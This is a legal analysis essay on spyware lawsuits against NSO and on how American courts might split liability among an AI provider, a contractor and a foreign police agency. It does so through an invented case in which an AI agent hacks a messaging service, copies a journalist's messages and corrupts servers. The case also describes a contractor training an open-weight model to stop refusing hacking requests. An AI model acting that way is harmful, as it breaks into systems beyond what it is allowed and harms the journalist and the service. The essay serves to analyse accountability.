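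NSO fought for more than a year over what it had to disclose, arguing that Israeli law restricted what it could hand over. American courts weigh foreign secrecy law against the importance of the evidence, among other factors, under a Ninth Circuit case called *Richmark*. In November 2023 Hamilton ruled that NSO had to produce information that was sufficiently specific and important to the claims.

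NSO then offered only the part of Pegasus that installs the spyware. Hamilton rejected this in February 2024 because WhatsApp also alleged that Pegasus had taken information from the phones. She ordered NSO to show the product's "full functionality". NSO replied that she had not ordered it to produce source code, so she issued another order saying that she had. NSO eventually produced code from a single server and let only Israeli citizens look at it, and only in Israel. It suggested that WhatsApp hire Israeli lawyers or ask the Israeli government for an export licence. Hamilton called the arrangement "simply impracticable" for a lawsuit in California. NSO had also withheld internal emails.

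Vendors may have less choice about producing evidence than it seems. Yuval Sasson, an Israeli lawyer who has represented NSO, according to press reports, told Berger that a vendor in this position faces an "impossible dilemma", because it can either obey Israeli secrecy rules and lose the case, or defend itself and damage its relations with the government that licenses its sales. That is a fair complaint about Israel's rules, but it is not a good reason to deny WhatsApp the evidence. If secrecy excused a vendor from producing evidence, any government could protect its spyware industry from foreign courts by classifying the code.

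### Methods that plaintiffs withhold

Suing can also put a platform's own secrets at risk. Apple sued NSO in November 2021, accusing it of using Apple accounts and servers to attack iPhones. In January 2024, Judge Donato refused to send the case to Israel because Apple's headquarters, witnesses and evidence were in his district. The two sides began discovery, but in September Apple asked to withdraw the case. It argued that NSO was now a much weaker threat, and that discovery could expose information Apple used to protect its customers. El Faro reports that digital rights groups criticised Apple's decision. The court granted the request in November.

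WhatsApp continued its case, but it met the same problem when it tried to enforce its injunction. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had created new WhatsApp accounts and sent malicious links. Its evidence was a single declaration from Andrew Blaich, an investigator on Meta's threat intelligence team. He attributed 23 accounts to NSO because of "technical and behavioral signatures" that Meta associated with NSO's testing, including registration patterns and connections to servers that NSO was known to control. WhatsApp did not disclose the details, because spyware vendors could use them to avoid detection.

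Hamilton refused the request on October 16. A party seeking contempt needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in an ordinary civil claim. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it provided. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, points out that she found only that WhatsApp had not proved a violation, not that NSO had obeyed the injunction. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry".

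Krapiva's warning overstates a real problem. WhatsApp could have submitted its evidence without making it public, because American judges can seal evidence and restrict it to lawyers and outside experts. But NSO's side would still have to see enough to answer the accusation, and a detection method loses most of its value once the people it detects learn how it works. Hamilton's ruling is still hard to fault on its own terms, because contempt can bring heavy penalties, and a judge should not impose them on the word of one employee of the opposing party when nobody can check that employee's reasoning.

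### An American defendant

Most of these obstacles arise because NSO is Israeli. Anyone can sue a company in the state where it is incorporated or headquartered, over almost anything. A journalist who sued a San Francisco model provider in California would not have to show that the attack passed through a Californian server or that the provider directed its conduct at California. The provider could still argue against liability on the ground that the police chose the target, but that argument would not defeat jurisdiction. A Chinese or French provider sued in California would be in much the same position as NSO.

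Where the provider keeps its assets also matters. If NSO refused to pay WhatsApp, WhatsApp might have to ask an Israeli court to enforce the judgment. A plaintiff who wins against an American provider can collect from its bank accounts, and a judge can enforce an injunction against managers who live nearby.

If a hosted agent entered an email company's systems, the company would be as well placed to sue as WhatsApp was, because it would have records of the attack and money for lawyers. But it may be less willing. Berger argues that technology companies can act as unofficial regulators of spyware only if they accept the burdens of doing so, and Apple eventually did not. Suing a model provider would be even more awkward for Google, which runs Gmail, develops Gemini and has invested in Anthropic, or for Microsoft, which runs Outlook and has invested in OpenAI. Either company may prefer to talk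 to the provider privately rather than set a precedent that could be used against its own models.

### What the provider's logs could prove

A victim first has to discover that someone used a model against her. Pegasus leaves traces on a phone that researchers can find years later, and an agent that breaks into an email account leaves them in the email company's records. A model that works out a journalist's sources from call records leaves nothing on her devices. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a US surveillance law by lawyers, journalists and others because they could not show that the government was watching them or was about to. The journalist might have no case until an officer disclosed the model's use or the provider warned her.

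If she does find out and sues, the provider of a hosted model may have far better evidence than WhatsApp got from NSO. Its logs could show what the officer asked, what the model answered and which systems an agent entered. A court can order an American company to produce them. In the copyright litigation that the *New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The journalist's request would be narrower but more intrusive, because it would seek the records of one identified police force.

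| How the police use the model | What the provider could hand over |
|---|---|
| Hosted, with logs | Requests, answers and the agent's actions |
| Hosted, under a contract that rules out keeping requests | Billing and account records, and perhaps safety alerts |
| Hosted, with stored logs that only the police can decrypt | Unreadable logs, plus the time and size of each request |
| On the police's own servers | The contract, sales messages, support requests and any custom training data |
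| As an open-weight download | Usually nothing about this user |

Even the poorer records can be useful when combined. Suppose an email company's logs show that an attack came from the provider's servers between 2:02 and 2:40 one afternoon. If the provider's billing records show that only one customer was running an agent on those servers then, the journalist has good evidence of who did it, even if nobody can read the requests.

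Deleted logs are a harder problem because American companies may delete records routinely until they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If a provider keeps requests for 30 days and the journalist learns of the search five months later, the records are gone and the provider has broken no rule of evidence. A letter from a research group naming her and the police force would probably oblige the provider to save what it still had. If it then lost the logs carelessly, a federal judge could order measures to repair the harm to her case. But the judge could tell the jury to assume the logs were unfavourable to the provider only if it had meant to deprive her of them. NSO's position was worse because it still had the code and would not properly produce it.

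Encryption limits what a court can get from the provider, because the provider cannot hand over a key it does not have. The foreign police force that holds the key is probably immune from suit and unlikely to help. A judge could still ask why the provider agreed to keep logs it could not decrypt. A sanction would be hard to justify if the provider had a legitimate security reason and agreed long before the dispute, but much easier if it switched the police force to encrypted logs after receiving a complaint about the force.

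If the police run the model themselves, they hold the relevant logs, but the journalist could still get the provider's documents. A request to tune the model on reporters' call records, or a support engineer's notes on a failed search, might be better evidence of what the provider knew than the logs.

An American provider cannot cite Israeli secrecy law, but the US government can sometimes keep secrets out of court by claiming the state secrets privilege. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them abroad to be tortured. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit because litigating it would have risked revealing state secrets. A provider sued over its work for an American intelligence agency could benefit from the same privilege if the government claimed it. A foreign police force cannot claim the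 privilege, so if the provider had worked for one, a judge would probably weigh that country's secrecy laws as Hamilton weighed Israel's.

The contempt ruling could also count against a provider. If a provider defends itself by saying it monitors carefully, the journalist will ask how the monitoring works and why it missed the officer's requests. The provider may not want to explain, since other customers could learn to evade its filters. Hamilton's reasoning suggests that a judge would give little weight to a general assurance from one of the provider's engineers. The provider would have to reveal more, under seal if necessary, or rely on other evidence that it took care.

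### Foreign victims of foreign agencies

Suppose the journalist is Salvadoran and Salvadoran police used a Californian provider's hosted model to find her sources. The California court has jurisdiction, but the provider can ask it to decline the case. The leading precedent favours the provider. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed a judge to dismiss a suit against American manufacturers over a plane crash in Scotland. The victims were Scottish, and much of the evidence was in Scotland. The Court gave little weight to Scottish law being less favourable to the plaintiff.

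The journalist has a stronger case for suing in California than the El Faro plaintiffs did. The provider's logs, engineers and safety records are probably in the United States, so comparing where the evidence is, as Donato did, would now favour California. She could also argue that El Salvador is not an adequate alternative, because its courts would be judging its own police. Dada told El Faro that many of his colleagues had gone into exile because of government persecution. Immergut accepted in 2023 that, on Alhathloul's account, the Emirates would be a hostile place to bring her claims. But the provider could fairly reply that the police files are in El Salvador and that no American court could compel the police to produce them.

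The American judge might also find that she has no claim under American law. If an agent broke into her email from servers in California, she could try suing under the CFAA, which covers many computers abroad. Individuals can usually do so only if the hacking physically injured someone or caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, such as the cost of investigating the attack. If the model only analysed call records, she would have to rely on state tort law or Salvadoran law, and the judge would decide which applied. She would also need to show that the police found her source because of the model rather than through an informer. The provider's logs might prove that the model gave the police his name, but only the police know how they used it.

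## How a court might divide the blame, a worked case

In this invented case, a foreign police agency buys an investigation product from a small contractor. The product runs on an AI model developed by another company, the provider. An officer types in a journalist's name and asks for her private messages. Working as an agent, the model finds a flaw in the messaging service she uses, enters its servers and copies six months of messages. It also corrupts files on several servers, and the service spends $500,000 on repairs.

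The contractor knew the agency wanted messages from people who had not agreed to hand them over, and it never asked how the agent would get the messages. The provider bans hacking in its terms, and nobody there had heard of the officer or the journalist. But the provider had never asked which agencies the contractor sold to. The provider, the contractor and the service are all Californian companies, so jurisdiction is not a problem. The journalist lives in the agency's country.

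An American court would probably dismiss any claim against the agency because of its sovereign immunity, regardless of how the provider had supplied the model. That would leave the provider and the contractor as defendants.

### If the provider hosts the model

In the first version, the model and its tools run on the provider's servers, so the provider's computers entered the service's systems. The service's CFAA claim against the provider would still probably fail, because nobody at the provider intended or agreed to a break-in. A negligence claim is more promising. The service could argue that a careful provider would have asked who the contractor's customers were, or would have stopped an agent that was visibly attacking another company. The provider would answer that the service suffered only a financial loss, which negligence law rarely compensates. The service could point to its corrupted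 files as property damage, but courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts.

The service has a better CFAA claim against the contractor, since a deal to supply people's messages without their consent looks much like an agreement to break in. The contractor's best reply is that it expected the agency to use lawful methods, such as taking passwords from phones it had seized with a warrant, but a jury might not believe this because the contractor never asked about the methods.

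The journalist would probably get nothing from the provider. Her distress does not count towards the $5,000 loss that the CFAA usually requires, and negligence law seldom compensates distress alone. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets people sue over unauthorised access to stored messages, but only if the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. The Ninth Circuit held in *Freeman v. DirecTV* (2006) that the Act does not make people liable for merely helping others violate it. Her best claim is against the contractor, for intrusion into her private affairs under California law. That claim also requires intent, but it compensates distress. Either company could ask the judge to leave her case to the courts of her own country.

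### If the model runs on the agency's servers

Suppose instead that the contractor installs a copy of the model on the agency's servers. The provider's computers no longer enter anyone's system, so the CFAA claim against it is very weak. The service could still argue that the provider was careless to let an unvetted police force have a model that can hack. It could also bring a product liability claim, arguing that a safer design would have refused the officer's request. The provider would reply that it could not see the request or stop the agent, which is a good defense for the break-in but not for the decision to supply the model.

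Proof is a bigger problem for the service. Its records would show that an attack came from the agency's network, but probably not which model carried it out. The agency has the model's logs, so both claimants would depend on the contractor's files. If a support email shows one of the contractor's engineers fixing a failed search for the journalist's messages, the service has strong evidence of conspiracy and the journalist has a fairly strong privacy claim. Without such an email, the journalist may be unable to prove that the contractor meant anyone to enter her account.

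### If the contractor altered an open-weight model

In the third version, the contractor downloads a free model, trains it to stop refusing hacking requests and to find flaws in login systems, and installs it for the agency. The provider may not know the contractor exists.

The service could only argue that releasing the model was careless. The provider would say that the contractor could have used another open-weight model, and that the contractor added the skill that caused the damage. Product liability would probably not apply to a free release. These points would probably defeat the service's claim, unless the provider's own tests had shown how easily users could turn the model into a hacking tool. The journalist's claim against the provider would fail for the same reasons, and because her harm is distress.

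The result could differ under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which excuses a developer if someone else has substantially altered its AI model. Routine fine-tuning does not count as substantial alteration.

This version of the case is the worst for the contractor. It built a tool for breaking in, as NSO did, and both claimants can use its retraining of the model as good evidence of intent.

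### Dividing the $500,000

Suppose the service wins against both companies, and the jury finds that the agency acted on purpose and the companies were only careless. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the agency, 25% to the contractor and 15% to the provider. Another jury might easily choose different figures. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, which would suggest a share above 15% for the provider. In the open-weight version, a jury might well assign the provider less.

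Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The agency's share is $300,000, the contractor's $125,000 and the provider's $75,000. Since the agency is immune, the service recovers $200,000 and bears the other $300,000.

Under joint and several liability, the service can collect the full $500,000 from either company, but no more than that in total. It would probably pursue the provider, which has more money. The provider could then seek contribution, a payment from another wrongdoer towards a loss they both caused. How much it gets depends on who bears the agency's share. If the court makes the contractor pay only its own 25%, the provider recovers $125,000 and bears the remaining $375,000. If the court splits the agency's share between the companies in proportion to their fault, the contractor bears 25/40 of the loss ($312,500) and the provider 15/40 ($187,500). In *Paradise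 Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court split an insolvent defendant's share this way, and a court could do the same with an immune defendant's share.

Indemnity moves a loss from one party to another, usually under a contract. If the contractor had promised to indemnify the provider in full and could afford it, the provider would end up paying nothing.

| Rule | Provider finally pays | Contractor finally pays | Service recovers |
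|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $75,000 | $125,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, with the agency's share split by fault | $187,500 | $312,500 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several, with the contractor paying only its own share | $375,000 | $125,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several, with a bankrupt contractor | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several, with full indemnity from the contractor | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

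States differ on which rule applies. Under California's Proposition 51, adopted in 1986, each defendant who shares fault is liable only for its own share of non-economic damages, such as distress, but can still be jointly liable for economic ones. Repair costs are economic, so the provider could owe the service the full $500,000. Hawaii has generally abolished joint liability but keeps it for some claims, including product liability and intentional wrongs, according to a 2020 chart by the law firm White and Williams. The provider might owe $75,000 there if the service won in negligence, and up to $500,000 if it won in product liability.

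Several liability protects the provider much less if the jury cannot assign fault to an immune party. The jury would then divide the whole loss between the two companies. If it kept the same proportions, the provider would owe $187,500. But California counts the fault of at least some immune parties. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), its Supreme Court let the maker of a grape harvester reduce its share of a worker's non-economic damages because of his employer's fault, even though the worker could not sue the employer.

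### Sharing fault with an intentional wrongdoer

The agency broke in deliberately, and some courts doubt that a careless company should pay less because someone else did deliberate harm. Californian courts have allowed the reduction. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's car park sued the bar over poor security. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim, and the bar had to pay only 20% of the non-economic damages.

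Tennessee's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), a case about a psychiatrist who failed to protect a nurse from a violent patient. It held that the jury should not compare his fault with the patient's, because the attack was the danger he should have guarded against. On that reasoning, the agency's 60% share of the fault would not reduce what the provider owed.

The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, proposes a compromise. The jury assigns shares, but a defendant that failed to protect the victim from a specific risk of intentional harm is liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The provider would then owe up to 75%, or $375,000, even in a state with several liability. This seems right if the provider's mistake was ignoring the danger that police would use its model to hack, but it would be harsh if the mistake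 was unrelated, such as a fault that made the agent corrupt files.

A company that acted intentionally would be even worse off. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), a jury assigned a sheriff's deputy 20% of the fault for a man's death, but he had to pay all $8 million of the non-economic damages because he had committed battery. Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* (2014) says that such a finding reduces a defendant's benefit from Proposition 51. If the journalist proved that the contractor intended the intrusion, and the jury valued her distress at $100,000, the contractor could owe the full $100,000 rather than $25,000.

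Conspirators are generally each liable for the whole loss, so a contractor that had conspired with the agency could owe the service $500,000 whatever its share of the fault. Many states also deny contribution to anyone who injured the victim intentionally. The CFAA has no provision for contribution, so there may be no federal right to it, and the Supreme Court refused to create one for antitrust cases in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). A provider that had to pay under the CFAA might therefore recover from the contractor only if their contract provided for it.

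### What the contracts say

AI companies' standard terms shift most of this loss to their customers. If the provider had used Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contractor would be the customer and the agency would be one of its users. The contractor would have to defend the provider against the service's lawsuit and pay any judgment because a user had broken the usage policy, even if the contractor had followed the policy itself.

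The contractor's indemnity has no upper limit, but it does not apply to the extent that the allegation arises from the provider's own violation of the law. The service's complaint would certainly allege such a violation, so the contractor could refuse to pay for the CFAA claim and perhaps even to defend the provider against it. The contractor could also argue that the indemnity does not cover the provider's own negligence, because California courts are often reluctant to read an indemnity that broadly unless its wording is clear.

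The terms also create a conflict of interest by letting the party paying for the defence control it. The contractor would choose the provider's lawyers and strategy, even though it would benefit from showing that the provider's model was to blame.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement requires more of the customer, who must also cover claims related to any application it builds with OpenAI's models, so the contractor could have to pay even if nobody had broken OpenAI's rules. The indemnity clause has no exception for OpenAI's own violations of law, though a court might refuse to enforce it in such a case. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make users of its Dots agents and related features responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them appropriately.

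In return, both companies indemnify customers only against intellectual property claims, and they limit most of their other liability to a customer to what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the contractor had paid the provider $40,000 that year and the service collected the full $500,000 from the contractor. If the contractor then sought contribution, the provider would argue that the contract limited its share to $40,000. The service and the journalist signed neither company's contract, so these terms don't bind them, and they can sue the provider for the full amount. The provider could then seek repayment under the contractor's unlimited indemnity, but a small contractor can pay only what its assets and insurance cover.

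The provider's contractual protection also depends on how it supplied the model. OpenAI's service terms apply the same liability limits to software that customers install on their own systems, but the terms describe this software as modules that connect to OpenAI's services, so a complete model on a police server would need a separate agreement. Among open-weight licences, the widely used MIT licence disclaims liability to users but doesn't require them to indemnify the developer, whereas Meta's licence for its Llama models does require indemnity.

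The Future of Life Institute's bill would change this arrangement by voiding any contract that makes another company in the supply chain indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill. The provider could still seek contribution based on each company's role in the harm, and a court would consider what each knew about the model's risks.

### When the customer is a government

The contractor might be able to recover money from the agency even though the service cannot. A foreign state can waive its sovereign immunity, and immunity usually does not cover commercial dealings such as buying software. If the agency had promised in its purchase contract to cover claims over misuse, the contractor could argue that it was suing over a commercial promise, not over police surveillance. The agency's $300,000 share might then reach the service through the contractor. Collecting from a foreign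 state is difficult even after winning in court, so the contractor would do better to ask for a deposit or a bank guarantee before delivering the product.

An American agency usually cannot make such a promise. The Anti-Deficiency Act stops officials from committing money Congress has not provided. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, uses a standard clause, *552.232-39 Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2018), that makes a supplier's standard terms unenforceable against the government if they would violate the Act by requiring the government to indemnify someone. A contractor that had promised to indemnify its model provider would then have nobody to pass the loss to.

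In June 2026 the GSA proposed a more detailed clause for language models that handle government data. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the clause gives separate duties to the model's developer, the system's operator, the company that integrates it and the company that provides the service. After a security incident, the contractor would have to report within 72 hours and preserve logs for 90 days. The contractor would also be responsible for the compliance of AI companies that may not know they are supporting a federal contract. These duties could help a jury decide who was careless. But the article discusses the costs of shutting down a system after the government ends a contract, not compensation for outsiders.

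### Whether insurance would pay

A standard general liability policy might not cover the service's repair costs even if it did not mention AI, because such policies usually do not treat electronic data as tangible property. The journalist's privacy claim is more likely to be covered, under the policy's "personal and advertising injury" coverage.

Insurers can now exclude that too. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion in January 2026 for injuries and damage arising from generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) lists three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to coverage for a company's products and completed work.

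The contractor would probably turn to its errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional work. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. It reportedly removes coverage for any use or development of AI and for failing to meet legal duties when using AI. A contractor whose policy has that exclusion could have promised its provider unlimited indemnity with no insurance to back it.

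It is still unclear how many companies have these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them when he spoke to Claims Journal for an article that Carrier Management republished in July. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was reporting that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover. Policies without an exclusion may still cover AI by default, and some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk.

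A large provider could pay $500,000 without insurance, but it faces a bigger risk from a disaster or a very large group of claims. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance had not fully paid for.

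Insurance is least useful to a company that acted deliberately. California bars insurers from covering losses that the insured caused wilfully, and its courts do not allow insurance for punitive damages. ISO's new 2026 forms include a punitive damages exclusion that insurers can use in other states, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025).

### The facts that would change the result most

An ignored warning would hurt the provider more than almost anything else. Suppose that two months before the break-in, a research group had warned the provider that the contractor's product was attacking messaging services, and an employee had read the warning and done nothing. The provider could no longer claim ignorance, and a jury might raise its share from 15% to 40%. Under several liability it would then owe $200,000. If the jury also found malice, and the court allowed punitive damages at the nine-to-one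 ratio it used against NSO, the provider would owe another $1.8 million. The contractor would argue that its indemnity did not cover wilful misconduct, and the provider's insurer might refuse to pay for the same reason.

The warning would matter most for a hosted model, because the provider could have closed the contractor's account that day. It would matter less for a copy on the agency's servers, which the provider could not switch off. With an open-weight model, a warning before the release would damage the provider's case much more than one afterwards.

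Custom training could matter as much as a warning. If the provider had trained the hosted model to break into messaging services for this contractor, the service would have a serious CFAA claim against the provider. The provider could then owe the full $500,000 as a conspirator, even in a state that has abolished joint liability for careless defendants.

The most important fact for the journalist may be where she was. If she had been in London when the agent broke into her phone, she could probably sue the agency itself under English law for any psychiatric injury. In the United States, her claim would be strongest if she had been physically injured. If the police had used her messages to find her and beat her, negligence law would cover her medical bills, and in California each company found liable could owe the full amount.
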